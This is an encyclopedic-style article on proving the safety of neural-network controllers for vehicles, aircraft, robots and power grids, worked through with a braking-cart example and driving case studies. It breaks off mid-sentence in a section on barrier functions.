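# Safety verification of learned controllers in aerospace navigation, industrial robotics and energy-grid management

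## What it means to verify a learned controller

Safety verification of a learned controller means trying to prove, before a machine goes into use, that the neural network controlling it will keep it out of danger. A *learned controller* is a neural network that turns measurements, such as speeds, positions, voltages or camera images, into commands for a physical system, such as a braking force, a turn or a power setting. The work draws on control theory, which studies machines under feedback, and on formal verification, the part of computer science that proves statements about programs. Researchers in automated driving have combined the two into a procedure that others might apply to aircraft and spacecraft, industrial robots and power grids. Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026) argue in *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* that network controllers often do well in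 trials, but that a safety-critical machine needs a guarantee that trials alone cannot give.

### A cart and a wall

A simple example is a cart that rolls along a straight track towards a wall and must stop before reaching it. The cart, with its motor and brake, is the *plant*, which means the physical system under control or the mathematical model of it. The plant's *state* is the list of numbers that, with the inputs, determines what the plant does next. Here the state consists of the gap to the wall, g, in metres, and the speed, v, in metres per second.

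Once a second the controller reads the state and picks a command u, an acceleration between −2 m/s² (full brake) and +1 m/s² (full throttle). The floor may slope towards the wall, and the slope adds up to 0.4 m/s² of its own. This addition is a *disturbance* d, an input that the controller does not choose and that designers usually assume to lie within bounds. Unless the cart comes to rest within the second, its state one second later is

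v⁺ = v + u + d

g⁺ = g − v − (u + d)/2

The new state goes back to the controller, which issues the next command. This repeated interaction between controller and plant is called a *closed loop*. Examining the network alone, as a function from numbers to numbers, is open-loop analysis. The cart's operating domain is the range of gaps, speeds and slopes in which it has to work.

Nobody needs a neural network for this cart. Platzer (2012), in *Dynamic Logics of Dynamical Systems*, works out the same problem for a car before a stop light: with braking b, the vehicle can stop in time exactly when v² ≤ 2bg. On the steepest slope the cart's brake is worth only 1.6 m/s², so at 4 m/s it needs 5 metres. To keep accelerating at a rate A for another ε seconds, and still be able to brake afterwards, it needs more room:

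2bg ≥ v² + (A + b)(Aε² + 2εv)

That comes to about 13.8 metres for one second of full throttle at 4 m/s, again on the steepest slope. A programmer can write these two inequalities in a few lines of code, which a colleague can check by reading.

Engineers use neural networks as controllers when nobody can write the control rule or when the rule is too large to store. *Verification for Machine Learning, Autonomy, and Neural Networks Survey* (Xiang, Musau and colleagues, 2018) describes an approach to automated driving in which a network learns to steer from recorded camera images and a human driver's steering angles, since no one has a formula that turns pixels into a steering angle. ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft, began as a huge table of precomputed advisories. A set of neural networks then compressed the table by a factor of 1000, according to *Neural Network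 Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe* (Bak and Tran, 2022). A third motive is adaptation. *LeLaR* (2025) presents a satellite attitude controller that learned entirely in simulation, by deep reinforcement learning (trial and error against a reward). Engineers can't check any of these controllers by reading them, because the behaviour depends on thousands of trained weights, so they need another kind of check.

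### Testing and proof

Testing a learned controller means running the closed loop from a sample of starting states and watching for failures. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems*, by Corso, Moss and colleagues, reviews methods for testing in simulation. Some search for disturbances that make the system fail, while others look for the most likely failure or estimate the probability of failure.

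A single failed test falsifies the controller. Suppose the cart is 6 metres from the wall at 4 m/s, a state from which it could still stop, and the network commands neither brake nor throttle. One second later, even on a level floor, the cart has 2 metres left and needs 4 to stop. The starting state is a *counterexample*, a concrete state from which the controller breaks the property.

Passing tests does not prove a controller safe, because the states form a continuum and, as Platzer points out, any finite set of tests leaves infinitely many situations untried. An experiment by Bak and Tran on the ACAS Xu networks shows how badly even a large sample can mislead. They simulated 1.5 million random encounters between two aircraft and repeated this a hundred times. With both aircraft at the same altitude, a batch contained about 17 unsafe encounters on average. With the aircraft closing vertically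 as well, the average fell to 0.07, so the great majority of batches contained none. The system was still unsafe, and a systematic search backwards from the collision states usually produced its first counterexamples in less than a minute. The search later found a counterexample in which the system's own aircraft flew at 964 feet per second, while no unsafe encounter in the random runs of the same kind involved an own speed above 343 feet per second.

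*Verification* covers every state in a region at once. For the cart, it would prove that no combination of gap, speed and slope within the stated limits leads to the wall. It relies heavily on a neural network verifier, a program that proves a statement about a network's outputs over a whole region of inputs or finds an input that violates it. The program may also stop without doing either, so the possible results are verified, falsified and unknown.

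A verification method is *sound* if it never labels an unsafe controller safe, and *complete* if it always settles the question, given enough time. Safety depends on soundness, but soundness alone does not make a method useful, since a program that always returns "unknown" is sound. Usage varies a little. *Solving Probabilistic Verification Problems of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound* (2024) requires a sound algorithm to produce only genuine counterexamples as well as valid proofs, while *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks* (2019) counts a false alarm against completeness instead. Under the second usage, a sound tool may report a violation that does not exist, so someone has to check the counterexample by running it on the actual controller.

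A verifier can also give wrong results because of bugs in its code, even when the method it implements is sound. *SoundnessBench* (2024) tests for this using problems with deliberately hidden counterexamples, so a verifier that declares the property proved is wrong. The tests found bugs in three well-established verifiers.

### Why a true statement about the network is not enough

Suppose a verifier proves that the network commands full brake whenever the gap is below 5 metres. The proof doesn't show that the cart is safe, because it leaves out the plant, the physical system that the network controls. A cart that reaches the 5-metre mark at 6 m/s needs 9 metres to stop on a level floor and more than 11 on the slope, so it hits the wall even though the network commands full brake as proved.

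Much of the early work on the ACAS Xu networks had this form. A typical property is that if the other aircraft is directly ahead and approaching, the network will command a turn. Bak and Tran object that these open-loop properties concern a single run of the network, whereas a collision depends on how the aircraft responds and on the advisories that follow. They searched the closed loop and found an encounter in which the other aircraft approached from behind while the system's own aircraft was already moving clear of its path. The network commanded a turn that brought its aircraft back into the path, and the two collided. A property about aircraft directly ahead does not cover that case, and a longer list of open-loop properties would help only if someone had thought to include one that did.

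### From all future time to one step

The closed loop has to stay safe for as long as it runs. One way to check this is to compute the *reachable set*, which contains every state the loop can be in after one step, after two, and so on. The exact set is usually too complicated to compute, so tools enclose it in a larger one, and the error tends to grow with every step. *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* (2024) reports that approximation errors prevented leading closed-loop tools from giving any guarantee over unlimited time.

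The alternative is to find an *invariant set*, which is a set of states that the closed loop never leaves once it is inside. For a plant model f and a controller π that issues the command π(x) in state x, a set S is invariant if f(x, π(x), d) lies in S for every x in S and every allowed disturbance d.

A *controlled invariant set* does not depend on any particular controller. It is a set of states from each of which some allowed command keeps the plant inside. With U for the allowed commands and D for the allowed disturbances, S is controlled invariant if

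∀x ∈ S ∃u ∈ U ∀d ∈ D: f(x, u, d) ∈ S

In words, for every state in S there is an allowed command u that keeps the next state in S, whatever the disturbance d does. The controller must choose u before it knows d. *Automaton-based Implicit Controlled Invariant Set Computation for Discrete-Time Linear Systems* (2021) also treats the easier case in which the controller measures d before choosing u, as a cart with a slope sensor could.

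For the cart, the states with v² ≤ 3.2g form such a set. Suppose the cart starts on the edge of the set, at 5 metres and 4 m/s, and brakes fully on the steepest slope. After one second the speed is 2.4 m/s and the gap is 1.8 metres. Since 2.4² and 3.2 × 1.8 are both 5.76, the cart is still on the edge. On a gentler slope it ends up further inside. This is also the *maximal* controlled invariant set, the largest one within the operating domain, because from any state outside it the cart can hit the wall even under full braking. Ye, Zhang and Xu (2026), in *Computing the Maximal Controlled Invariant Set for Neural Network Control Systems*, define the maximal set, for plants without disturbance, as the union of all controlled invariant sets. It may be empty. If the floor could tilt so far that the brake no longer held the cart, no controller could guarantee safety from any state. *On the Limits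 of Robust Control Under Adversarial Disturbances* (2025) studies this situation in general. It considers the states that a controller can keep within the limits for one step, then two, then three, and so on. If these shrinking sets eventually become empty, no invariant set exists.

The gain from all this is an argument by induction. Selvaraj, Krook and colleagues (2022), in *On How to Not Prove Faulty Controllers Safe in Differential Dynamic Logic*, set out its three parts, which for the cart run as follows:

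1. The cart starts in S.
2. From every state in S, one round of controller and plant leads to a state in S.
3. No state in S is an accident.

If the cart is in S now, it will be in S one second from now, and by the same reasoning at every second after that. Only the second part involves the network, and only once. This reduces a question about an endless sequence of commands to a question about a single command over a whole region of states, which a neural network verifier can handle. This test is called the *containment check*. Controlled invariance alone is not enough, because it guarantees only that each state has a command that keeps the cart in S, and the network may well choose a different one.

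The cart's model moves in one-second steps. In general, a plant could leave S and return between two steps, but the cart cannot because it never rolls backwards. For continuous-time models, the counterpart to the one-step condition is that the motion must point back into S at every point on its boundary. *Safety verification of Neural-Network-based controllers* (Jouret, Saoud and Olaru, 2023) applies this condition to neural networks.

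### What the proof is about

Every part of this argument depends on f, which is a model. A proof therefore shows that the modelled cart stops before the modelled wall, and the result applies to the real cart only to the extent that the model fits it.

Errors in the model can make a controller easier to prove safe. Selvaraj and colleagues demonstrate two such errors with an automated car that must stop for obstacles. In one, the assumptions about the surroundings let obstacles move out of the way in response to whatever the controller does, so a controller that never brakes is proved safe. In the other, the assumptions are so restrictive that the car can only brake, and the proof succeeds without establishing anything about the controller. The result is "proved" in both cases, so it may not reveal either error.

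Verifiers also rely on a model of the network. They treat it as a function on exact real numbers, while the onboard computer rounds, so the order of operations can change the result. In ordinary 64-bit arithmetic with rounding downwards, 2⁵³ + 1 − 2⁵³ gives 0, but 2⁵³ − 2⁵³ + 1 gives 1. In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) exploited such differences to build networks that behave well in exact arithmetic but badly on particular hardware, and all the verifiers they tested were vulnerable. A network trained without such sabotage is unlikely to fail so badly, but its onboard computation still differs from the function the verifier analysed.

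A refutation under idealized assumptions usually carries over to real conditions better than a proof does. Bak and Tran assumed perfect sensors, an aircraft that obeys every advisory immediately and an intruder that flies straight. A proof of safety under those assumptions would have left many real conditions uncovered, but a collision under them is strong evidence against the system, because it should be safe at least when conditions are ideal.

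### Aircraft, robots and grids

In aerospace navigation, a learned controller chooses turns or thruster firings from measurements of the craft's own motion and of nearby objects. The ACAS Xu networks pick one of five advisories every second, ranging from a strong left turn to a strong right turn, with "clear of conflict" in the middle. The accident to rule out is a near mid-air collision, which Bak and Tran define as a horizontal separation of less than 500 feet with no vertical separation. In orbit, the controller may have to turn a satellite and hold it pointing in a fixed direction, as the controller in *LeLaR* did aboard the small satellite InnoCube, and the failure to rule out is a loss of pointing. It may also have to approach another object. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (2026), a workshop report, describes a service vehicle that has to grasp a piece of debris with a robotic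 arm and draw it in. The accident to rule out there is a collision with the debris.

A learned controller for an industrial robot would convert joint positions and camera images into joint movements, to pick up or assemble parts. People often work within the robot's reach, and most of the accidents that matter involve them. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* describes a gantry robot that hangs from the ceiling of a simulated warehouse and must keep a set distance from the human operator. Coming any closer counts as a violation, even if the robot touches nobody. Another example in the same work is a robot that hands table legs to a person and should let go only when the person's gaze, hand position and grip are right.

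The state of a power grid consists of the voltages at its nodes, the frequency of its alternating current and the flows along its lines. A learned controller would read some of these and adjust the output of generators, batteries or the inverters that connect solar panels. The disturbance is mostly demand for electricity and the weather. An accident is a voltage or frequency outside its permitted range, or a current above a line's capacity. Protective equipment then disconnects the affected parts, and each disconnection shifts load onto the rest of the grid, so a local fault can grow into a blackout.

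## How the method works in automated driving

If the wall in the cart example is replaced with another car, which may itself brake, the task becomes adaptive cruise control. The controller holds the speed the driver sets and slows down when a slower car appears ahead. In *Compositional code-level safety verification for automated driving controllers*, Nenchev, Imrie and colleagues (2025) present CoCoSaFe, a procedure for verifying such controllers together with lane keeping, which steers a car along the middle of its lane. Nenchev, Imrie and colleagues (2024) had first tried the idea on cruise control alone, in *Code-level Safety Verification for Automated Driving*.

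In CoCoSaFe, engineers first write down the operating domain and a model of the vehicle, then divide the task between controllers, and finally check each controller's C++ code against a safe set. Most earlier proofs about driving covered only an abstract model of the controller, so they could miss errors in the code itself.

### The operating domain and the vehicle model

The state for cruise control consists of the car's speed v, the lead car's speed v_T and the gap h between them. The central safety requirement, taken from the ISO standard for these systems, concerns the *time headway* h/v, which is how long the car would take to cover the gap at its present speed if the lead car stopped dead. In the case study, the time headway must stay at or above 0.8 seconds, the gap between 5 and 200 metres, and both speeds between 1 and 130 km/h. The car can brake at up to 4 m/s² and accelerate at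 up to 2 m/s². The disturbance is the lead car's acceleration a_T, which the study assumes is between −2 and +1 m/s².

The controller issues an acceleration a and holds it for t_s = 0.2 seconds. The next state is then

v⁺ = v + t_s a

v_T⁺ = v_T + t_s a_T

h⁺ = h + t_s (v_T − v) + ½ t_s² (a_T − a)

or, in matrix form, x⁺ = Ax + Ba + Ea_T. These equations are exact at the sampling instants as long as both accelerations stay constant in between. Within a step the gap can dip slightly lower than at either end, but with these limits the dip is at most 2.5 centimetres.

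The model is simple because it omits air drag and rolling resistance, on the assumption that the car's low-level engine and brake controllers cancel them out.

A usable model has to restrict the lead car's acceleration at the ends of its speed range. The lead car's speed depends only on its own acceleration, so if the model allowed it to accelerate at 1 m/s² indefinitely, it would pass 130 km/h whatever the controller did, and no state would be safe in the required sense.

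### Splitting speed from steering

Cruise control and lane keeping affect each other through the physics of the car. A car that points slightly away from the lane drifts sideways faster at higher speed, and a car in a tight bend skids if it goes too fast. CoCoSaFe handles this with *assume-guarantee contracts*, which state what each subsystem may assume about the others and what it guarantees in return.

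The lane keeper guarantees that the curvature κ of the car's path (one divided by the radius of the bend) stays within its limits, and it assumes that the speed does too. The cruise controller assumes the limits on curvature and guarantees a speed at which the tyres can hold the car in the bend:

v ≤ √(gμ/κ)

Here g is the acceleration due to gravity and μ is the coefficient of friction between tyres and road, which the study sets at 0.8. In the tightest bend it considers, with a radius of just under 7 metres, the limit is 7.2 m/s, or 26 km/h. At a radius of 167 metres the limit is about 130 km/h, the top of the speed range, so gentler bends impose no restriction. The first list of requirements did not include this speed limit. The engineers identified it when they tried to split the system and then added it to the list, as the procedure allows.

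Each controller now has its own small model. The lane-keeping model has two states, the distance d from the lane's centre and the heading θ, and treats the direction of the road as a disturbance. It still multiplies speed by heading, so it is linear only at a fixed speed. Nenchev and colleagues therefore divide the speed range into segments and use the safe set for the highest speed in each, since safe sets shrink as speed rises. They divide the curvature range in the same way for the cruise controller. They then prove that if each controller passes its own check, the whole car respects all the limits. Each check relies only on the agreed ranges for the other subsystem, so the argument isn't circular.

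The remaining weakness is that a set computed for one segment is invariant only while the curvature stays in that segment. A car at 120 km/h may be inside the set for a gentle bend but far outside the one for a hairpin, so a sudden change of curvature can put it in an unsafe state even though the cruise controller has worked correctly. A designer could avoid this by using the tightest bend's speed limit everywhere, but that would be useless on a motorway. The alternative is to give the controller a preview of the road. Nenchev and colleagues suggest adding the upcoming curvature values as extra states, but they did not do so in the case study.

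### The safe sets

For each segment, an existing algorithm computes the maximal controlled invariant set or a slightly smaller set inside it. *Using control synthesis to generate corner cases* (2018) describes this computation as a game between the control input and the disturbance, where the maximal set is the set of states from which the control input can win. Other methods can also compute such sets, and a new machine may require them.

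Because the models are linear, each set is a polytope, a region with flat faces, and a list of linear inequalities describes it: S = {x : Px ≤ q}. Each row of P and q is one inequality. The 0.8-second headway limit, for example, becomes 0.8v − h ≤ 0. The containment check then requires

P(Ax + Bu + Ed) ≤ q

for every state x in S and every allowed disturbance d, where u is the controller's command in state x. For cruise control, u is the acceleration a and d is the lead car's acceleration a_T.

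The study computed 10 sets for cruise control, each in 0.2 to 6 minutes. They range from 79 inequalities at the lowest curvatures to 546 at the highest. The 13 sets for lane keeping are simpler, with 8 to 74 inequalities each, and took about half a minute apiece. Engineers compute the sets once and can then use them to check every controller.

The 2024 study used smaller sets and defined them differently. Nenchev and colleagues treated the lead car's acceleration as one of the inputs that could keep the state inside the set, so a state could qualify even if it was safe only when the lead car accelerated favourably. Passing a check against such a set is still a proof, provided the check covers every lead-car acceleration. A failure is harder to interpret, because the counterexample may be a state from which no controller could guarantee safety. The 2025 version removes this doubt by requiring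 safety under the worst lead-car behaviour.

### One step by hand

Suppose the car is travelling at 20 m/s, 16.4 metres behind a lead car at 18 m/s. The time headway is 0.82 seconds, just above the limit. The lead car now brakes at 2 m/s².

If the controller commands full braking, a = −4, the next state is

v⁺ = 20 − 0.8 = 19.2 m/s

h⁺ = 16.4 + 0.2 × (18 − 20) + 0.02 × (−2 + 4) = 16.04 m

The time headway rises to 16.04/19.2 = 0.835 seconds, so the command passes. If the controller accelerates at 1 m/s² instead, the speed becomes 20.2 m/s, the gap 15.94 metres and the time headway 0.789 seconds. The car is too close, so the original state is a counterexample.

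Unlike in that example, the controller has no safe command when the car is travelling at 30 m/s, 24 metres behind a lead car travelling at 10 m/s. The time headway is exactly 0.8 seconds, so the state lies within the operating domain. But even under full braking, the gap falls to about 20 metres and the headway to 0.69 seconds one step later. No controller can prevent this, so the state lies outside the safe set.

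The car needs a much larger gap to be safe at those speeds. Braking from 30 m/s to the lowest speed in the model, 1 km/h, takes 112.5 metres. In the same time, a lead car braking as hard as it can from 10 m/s covers about 25.7 metres. To keep the 5-metre minimum gap, the car must start at least 91.8 metres behind, almost four times the distance the headway limit alone requires. The 79 or more inequalities of a safe set encode requirements like this for every combination of speeds. The actual check applies all of them, not just the headway limit tested in the hand calculation.

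### Checking the code

CoCoSaFe checks an ordinary controller with a *bounded model checker*, a program that searches for violations in all executions of code up to a set number of loop steps. The engineers write a short test program around the controller. This program picks an arbitrary state and disturbance, keeps them only if the state is in the safe set, calls the controller, computes the next state from the model, and asserts that the next state is also in the safe set. The model checker treats the initial state as an unknown and searches for any value that makes the assertion fail.

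The bound on loop steps normally limits what such a tool can prove, because a violation may occur beyond it. The bound matters much less here because the containment check covers a single step of driving, which leaves only the loops inside the controller's code to unroll. It must be at least as large as the longest of these loops. Earlier applications of model checking to cruise control unrolled the driving itself, and the running time of such methods generally grows exponentially with the number of steps. The tool also finds ordinary programming errors, such as integer overflows and reads beyond the end of an array.

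Verifying a controller with memory takes an extra step. One of the lane keepers adds up its past distance errors, so its command depends on more than the car's current position and heading. The engineers included this running sum as a third state when they computed the safe sets, and the model checker could then vary it like the other two.

### Three steps for a neural network

The same model checker fails on the study's neural network, a cruise controller that learned from recorded driving and from trial and error in simulation. The network has three inputs, one hidden layer of 30 neurons and a single output, with 151 adjustable numbers in all. It is tiny by current standards, but the model checker reached its one-hour limit on every safe set.

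The number of branches is a more likely reason than the amount of code, which can be ruled out because the same tool handled a conventional controller with more than three times as many lines. Each hidden neuron is either on or off, which in theory gives 2³⁰ combinations, about a billion. With three inputs, at most 4,526 of these can occur, but a general-purpose code checker cannot quickly determine which.

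CoCoSaFe therefore splits the check into three steps:

1. The model checker runs the real network, with its surrounding code, on a few selected states.
2. The engineers replace the network with a much smaller stand-in that has the same inputs and outputs, here 3 hidden neurons with random weights. The model checker then examines the code that loads and runs the network. The stand-in does not have to drive safely.
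3. A neural network verifier called Marabou checks whether the real network passes the containment check over the whole safe set.

A controller counts as safe only if it passes all three steps. The combined result also depends on the assumption that the surrounding code handles the stand-in and the real network in the same way. The second step could miss an error that appears only with larger networks, such as an array too short for 30 neurons, and the first step would catch it only if one of the selected states triggered it.

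The case study used only two states, (0, 0, 0) and (15, 5, 5), which list speed, lead speed and gap in that order. Both lie outside the operating domain, because the first has a gap of zero and the second has a time headway of a third of a second. They exercise the code, but they can't show whether the network behaves safely within that domain.

### Which controllers passed

Nenchev and colleagues applied the procedure to seven controllers of types common in industry and research, four for cruise control and three for lane keeping.

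| Controller | Task | Lines of code | Result | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switching proportional | Cruise control | 10 | Falsified | 3.0 |
| Nonlinear (Intelligent Driver Model) | Cruise control | 15 | Falsified | 5.1 |
| Model-predictive | Cruise control | 5,521 | Verified | 6.1 |
| Neural network | Cruise control | 1,672 | Falsified | 21.4 |
| Proportional-integral | Lane keeping | 8 | Falsified | 2.5 |
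| Geometric | Lane keeping | 12 | Falsified | 4.9 |
| Model-predictive | Lane keeping | 1,521 | Verified | 7.8 |

Only the two model-predictive controllers passed. Such a controller uses a model of the plant to plan several steps ahead within the safety limits, then carries out the first step. The geometric lane keeper also passed after the researchers doubled one of its tuning parameters, so a refutation can lead directly to a repair.

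The neural network failed verification. Of the 21.4 minutes, checking the stand-in took 10.4, checking the two selected states took about 5 each, and Marabou's check of the network itself took only one. The paper's conclusion refers to verifying neural controllers, but the only one it tested failed, so CoCoSaFe's case study contains no proof that a network is safe.

The comparison slightly favored the model-predictive cruise controller. It received the lead car's acceleration as an input, and its designers built it around the same model and limits that the check uses. The network received only the three state variables. Nenchev and colleagues attribute the failures of the two simpler cruise controllers largely to this kind of missing information.

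The network's failure was also narrow. In its counterexample, the lead car brakes as hard as the model allows while the controlled car is already close behind. According to the 2024 study, where the same type of network failed in the same way, the network responds by braking almost as hard as it can. Near the edge of a maximal safe set, this may not be enough, because full braking can be the only command that keeps the car inside. A car that leaves the set will not necessarily crash, but it is no longer guaranteed to respect all the limits, including the 0.8-second headway.

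Whether a controller passes can also depend on the safe set. In 2024, Nenchev and colleagues tested each cruise controller against a series of increasingly large sets. The nonlinear controller passed with the smallest set and failed with the larger ones, which contain more demanding states. The pass was a valid proof for all future time, but it covered fewer starting states. A claim that a controller passed is therefore incomplete unless it names the set. Results also depend on the driver's settings. The 2025 results hold for a desired speed of 130 km/h and a desired headway of 1.8 seconds, and every other combination needs its own run.

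A follow-up study, *One Stack, Diverse Vehicles* (Nenchev, 2025), did produce a proof for a network. It checked a model-predictive controller and a 30-neuron network of the same design on three vehicle configurations. It included two effects that CoCoSaFe's case study had left out: a delay before the car carries out a command and a bounded error in its speed. The network passed on the configuration with a delay of 0.1 seconds, after 35.4 minutes of checking, and failed on those with delays of 0.2 and 0.4 seconds. The model-predictive controller failed only at the longest delay. These results do not overturn the earlier refutation, because the lead car in this study brakes at no more than 1 m/s², half the earlier limit.

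The extra realism made the safe sets harder to compute. The usual way to handle a delay is to treat each command that has not yet taken effect as another state, so each step of delay adds one state. The safe sets in the follow-up have between 3,642 and 9,460 inequalities, and the largest took half an hour to compute. Nenchev warns that longer delays make the computation much harder and that large disturbances may leave no safe set.

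### When the specification and the simulator disagree

All these results concern a model, but engineers usually train and test a network in a simulator. *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X* (Prebet, Teuber and Platzer, 2025) shows how much the model and the simulator can differ. It responds to a public challenge that supplied a written specification for a highway car and a simulator, highway-env, for training the car's controller.

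They began with a proof on paper, so to speak, which a computer checked. KeYmaera X is a theorem prover for systems that combine computer decisions with continuous motion. In the case they concentrate on, the car follows another in a single lane. Let x and v be its position and speed, x_o and v_o those of the car in front, and L the length of a car. The follower can always brake at a rate of at least b, while the car in front may brake at up to B. The follower is safe if it would still stop short of the car in front with both braking:

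x + v²/(2b) + L < x_o + v_o²/(2B)

As with the cart, any gentler command must leave enough room to brake at the next decision. The proof shows that a controller following this rule never causes a collision, however long the trip lasts. It holds for all parameter values, and the car's reaction time may vary up to a fixed maximum. CoCoSaFe's sets, by contrast, apply to one choice of parameter values and must be recomputed when any of them changes. However, the rule contains squared speeds, which most neural network verifiers cannot handle, so the team used a specialized one.

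The first difference between the specification and the simulator appeared before any network had been checked. In the specification, the action "brake" always slows a moving car. In the simulator's default configuration, it lowers a target speed by one step, and a separate controller then adjusts the car's speed towards the target. If the car is travelling at 10 m/s with a target of 20 m/s, "brake" lowers the target to 15 m/s and the car speeds up. The proof therefore does not cover the simulated car. The team switched the simulator to direct control of acceleration and trained a new network.

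That network was unsafe. The verifier found 14,917 regions of counterexamples in 3.6 hours, and simulations based on them produced 538 crashes with ordinary traffic. Braking would have avoided all of them. In a separate trial, the car in front made an emergency stop, and the network's car could brake only at its minimum guaranteed strength. The network crashed in 996 of 1,000 runs, although every run started from a state in which a safe response existed. Prebet and colleagues attribute this partly to the simulated traffic. The other cars follow the Intelligent Driver Model, which rarely brakes hard in this setting, so the network had little chance to learn about emergency stops.

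They then trained a second network with frequent emergency braking. It completed 1,000 test runs without a crash, but the verifier found 11,059 regions of counterexamples, thousands of which led to crashes in simulation.

In some of the new crashes, 181 with ordinary traffic and 40 with emergency braking, the car crashed even when it braked fully, which should have kept it safe under the theorem. The simulator caused these crashes because it moves the cars forward in coarse time steps, and the rounding of their motion turned near misses into collisions. With finer steps these crashes disappeared, while almost all of those caused by the network remained.

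Prebet and colleagues treated the specification as correct throughout and adjusted the simulator to fit it. They point out that this will not always be right, since a model can be wrong too, and many projects have no written specification. Anyone carrying out a verification therefore needs to replay and explain a counterexample before retraining the network.

### What the method relied on

The driving studies worked under conditions that another machine may not meet:

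- The plant had few states. Cruise control needed three and lane keeping two, and even one or two more for delayed commands made the safe sets far larger.
- The dynamics were linear or close to it. Lane keeping became linear only after the researchers had fixed the speed within each segment and simplified the geometry of steering.
- The disturbances had known bounds, and the bounds were tight enough to leave a safe set. A lead car that could brake harder would need a larger gap everywhere.
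- The system separated into subsystems that interact through a few quantities, here speed and curvature.
- Sensing was perfect. The controllers knew the true gap and speeds at all times, except in the follow-up, which allowed a small bounded error.
- The low-level controllers for engine, brakes and steering were stable and did what the high-level controller asked.
- The controller was fixed and deterministic, so the same state always produced the same command. A network that continues to learn in service would need a new check after every change.

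Nenchev and colleagues expect the method to carry over to other fields. They argue that many physical systems have specifications from which engineers can compute invariant sets, and that contracts suit systems made of interacting parts. They describe the final stage as "completely application agnostic" and name mobile robots and manipulators as future applications. Aerospace engineers already divide control tasks in a similar way.

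The same paper warns that its assumptions and models might not transfer to other areas, which could limit the framework's use. The two positions are compatible because they concern different stages. The containment check works with any polytope and any linear model, whether they describe cars or voltages. But someone must first supply that model, find a workable division into subsystems and obtain a non-empty safe set. For these steps, the driving studies could draw on well-established vehicle models and an existing separation between speed and steering.

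## Computing a safe set for a new machine

The driving studies computed their safe sets with an existing algorithm for linear plants with a few states. A satellite that turns about three axes is nonlinear, and a robot arm with seven joints has at least 14 states, so verifying their controllers may require another method. The available methods differ in the plants they apply to, what they can be used to prove, and how fast the computation grows with the number of states.

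### Removing the states that no command can save

The most direct method starts with every state the specification allows and keeps removing those from which no command holds the plant inside. Ye and colleagues use the *one-step predecessor* of a set S, written Pre(S), which contains every state from which some allowed command leads into S. A set is controlled invariant exactly when it lies inside its own predecessor. If there is a disturbance, the command must lead into S whatever the disturbance does. The recursion is

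S₀ = all allowed states

Sₖ₊₁ = Sₖ ∩ Pre(Sₖ)

and it stops when a round removes nothing. What remains is the maximal controlled invariant set.

Suppose the cart from the earlier example is moving at 4 m/s on the steepest slope, where full braking slows it at 1.6 m/s². At the start, every gap counts as safe. The first round removes gaps below 3.2 metres, because the cart covers that distance in the next second even under full braking. It covers another 1.6 metres in the following second and a final 0.2 metres before it stops, so the next two rounds raise the limit to 4.8 and then 5 metres. Further rounds leave the limit at 5 metres for this speed.

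When the plant, the limits and the disturbance bounds are all linear, every set in the recursion is a polytope. Each round moves the polytope's faces inwards to allow for the worst disturbance, lists the inequalities that a state and a command must satisfy together, and then eliminates the command from them. The elimination takes a lot of computation because it can multiply the number of inequalities. In driving, the method handled models with three state variables, or up to five with delayed commands.

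The recursion may also never finish, with each round removing a thinner slice than the last, and stopping early would leave a set that is too large. *Computing Robust Controlled Invariant Sets of Linear Systems* (2016) therefore tolerates a small violation δ of the limits on states and commands. The result is invariant under the relaxed limits, so an engineer whose real limits are strict can tighten them by δ beforehand. *Computing control invariant sets in high dimension is easy* (2018) gives other conditions for invariance and reports that procedures based on them still apply to linear plants with many states.

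### Hamilton-Jacobi reachability on a grid

The safe set of a nonlinear plant usually has curved edges, which a finite list of linear inequalities cannot describe exactly. Hamilton-Jacobi reachability instead stores a number at every point of a grid over the states. Engineers first choose a function ℓ(x) that is negative in accident states and positive elsewhere, such as the signed distance to the nearest obstacle. The stored number, V(x), is the lowest ℓ that the plant will reach from x if the controller applies the best commands under the worst possible disturbance. The states with V(x) ≥ 0 form the maximal safe set, also known as the viability kernel.

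The solver starts with V = ℓ and works backwards in small time steps. At each grid point, it finds the command that gives the highest value after the step under the worst disturbance, then keeps the smaller of that value and ℓ. *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions* (2026) explains that taking the smaller one ensures accident states never count as safe. The solver needs the plant's equations, the actuator limits, the failure states and the bounds on any disturbances, according to *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (2026). The equations can be nonlinear, and *Contract2Reach* (2026) assumes only that they are continuous and bounded, and that the motion changes at a limited rate as the state changes.

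With a suitable numerical scheme, the computed value converges to the true one as the grid and time steps become finer. Some error remains on any actual grid, so the computed safe set is a close approximation and may include a few unsafe states near its edge.

The main obstacle is the size of the grid. With M points per axis and n states it has Mⁿ points, which at 100 points per axis gives:

| States | Example | Grid points | Memory at 8 bytes per point |
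|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Cruise control | 10⁶ | 8 megabytes |
| 6 | Aircraft moving in a vertical plane | 10¹² | 8 terabytes |
| 14 | Robot arm with seven joints | 10²⁸ | 8 × 10¹⁶ terabytes |

A computer that updated 10¹⁸ points per second would need about 300 years for a single pass over the 14-state grid. *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) points out that searching for the best command by trying several settings of every input multiplies this work. Seven motors with ten settings each would require ten million trials at every grid point.

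*Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions* uses a grid of about 159 million points for an example with five states. The number is that low only because two of the axes have fewer than 20 points each. *Reliable Conditioned Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability via Subsolution Learning on Exact Local Windows* (2026) treats a grid solution as infeasible for a quadrotor with ten states.

Researchers have therefore trained neural networks to approximate V without a grid. *Gradient-Free Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Scalable Safety-Critical Control* (2026) reports accurate results on benchmark problems with up to 80 dimensions, but accuracy on benchmarks doesn't prove that a computed set is safe. In the quadrotor study, two earlier learning methods labelled almost every safe state correctly, but they also labelled as safe some states from which their own safety policy led to a collision.

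A learned set can still serve as a candidate, because the containment check does not depend on where the set came from. If the set contains no accident state and the controller passes the check, the proof is valid even though the learning method guarantees nothing. A failed check is harder to interpret, as it was with the safe sets in the 2024 driving study.

### Barrier and Lyapunov functions

A single formula can sometimes replace the grid. A *barrier function* h is zero or positive in the safe set and negative in every accident state. In a model with discrete steps, it must satisfy

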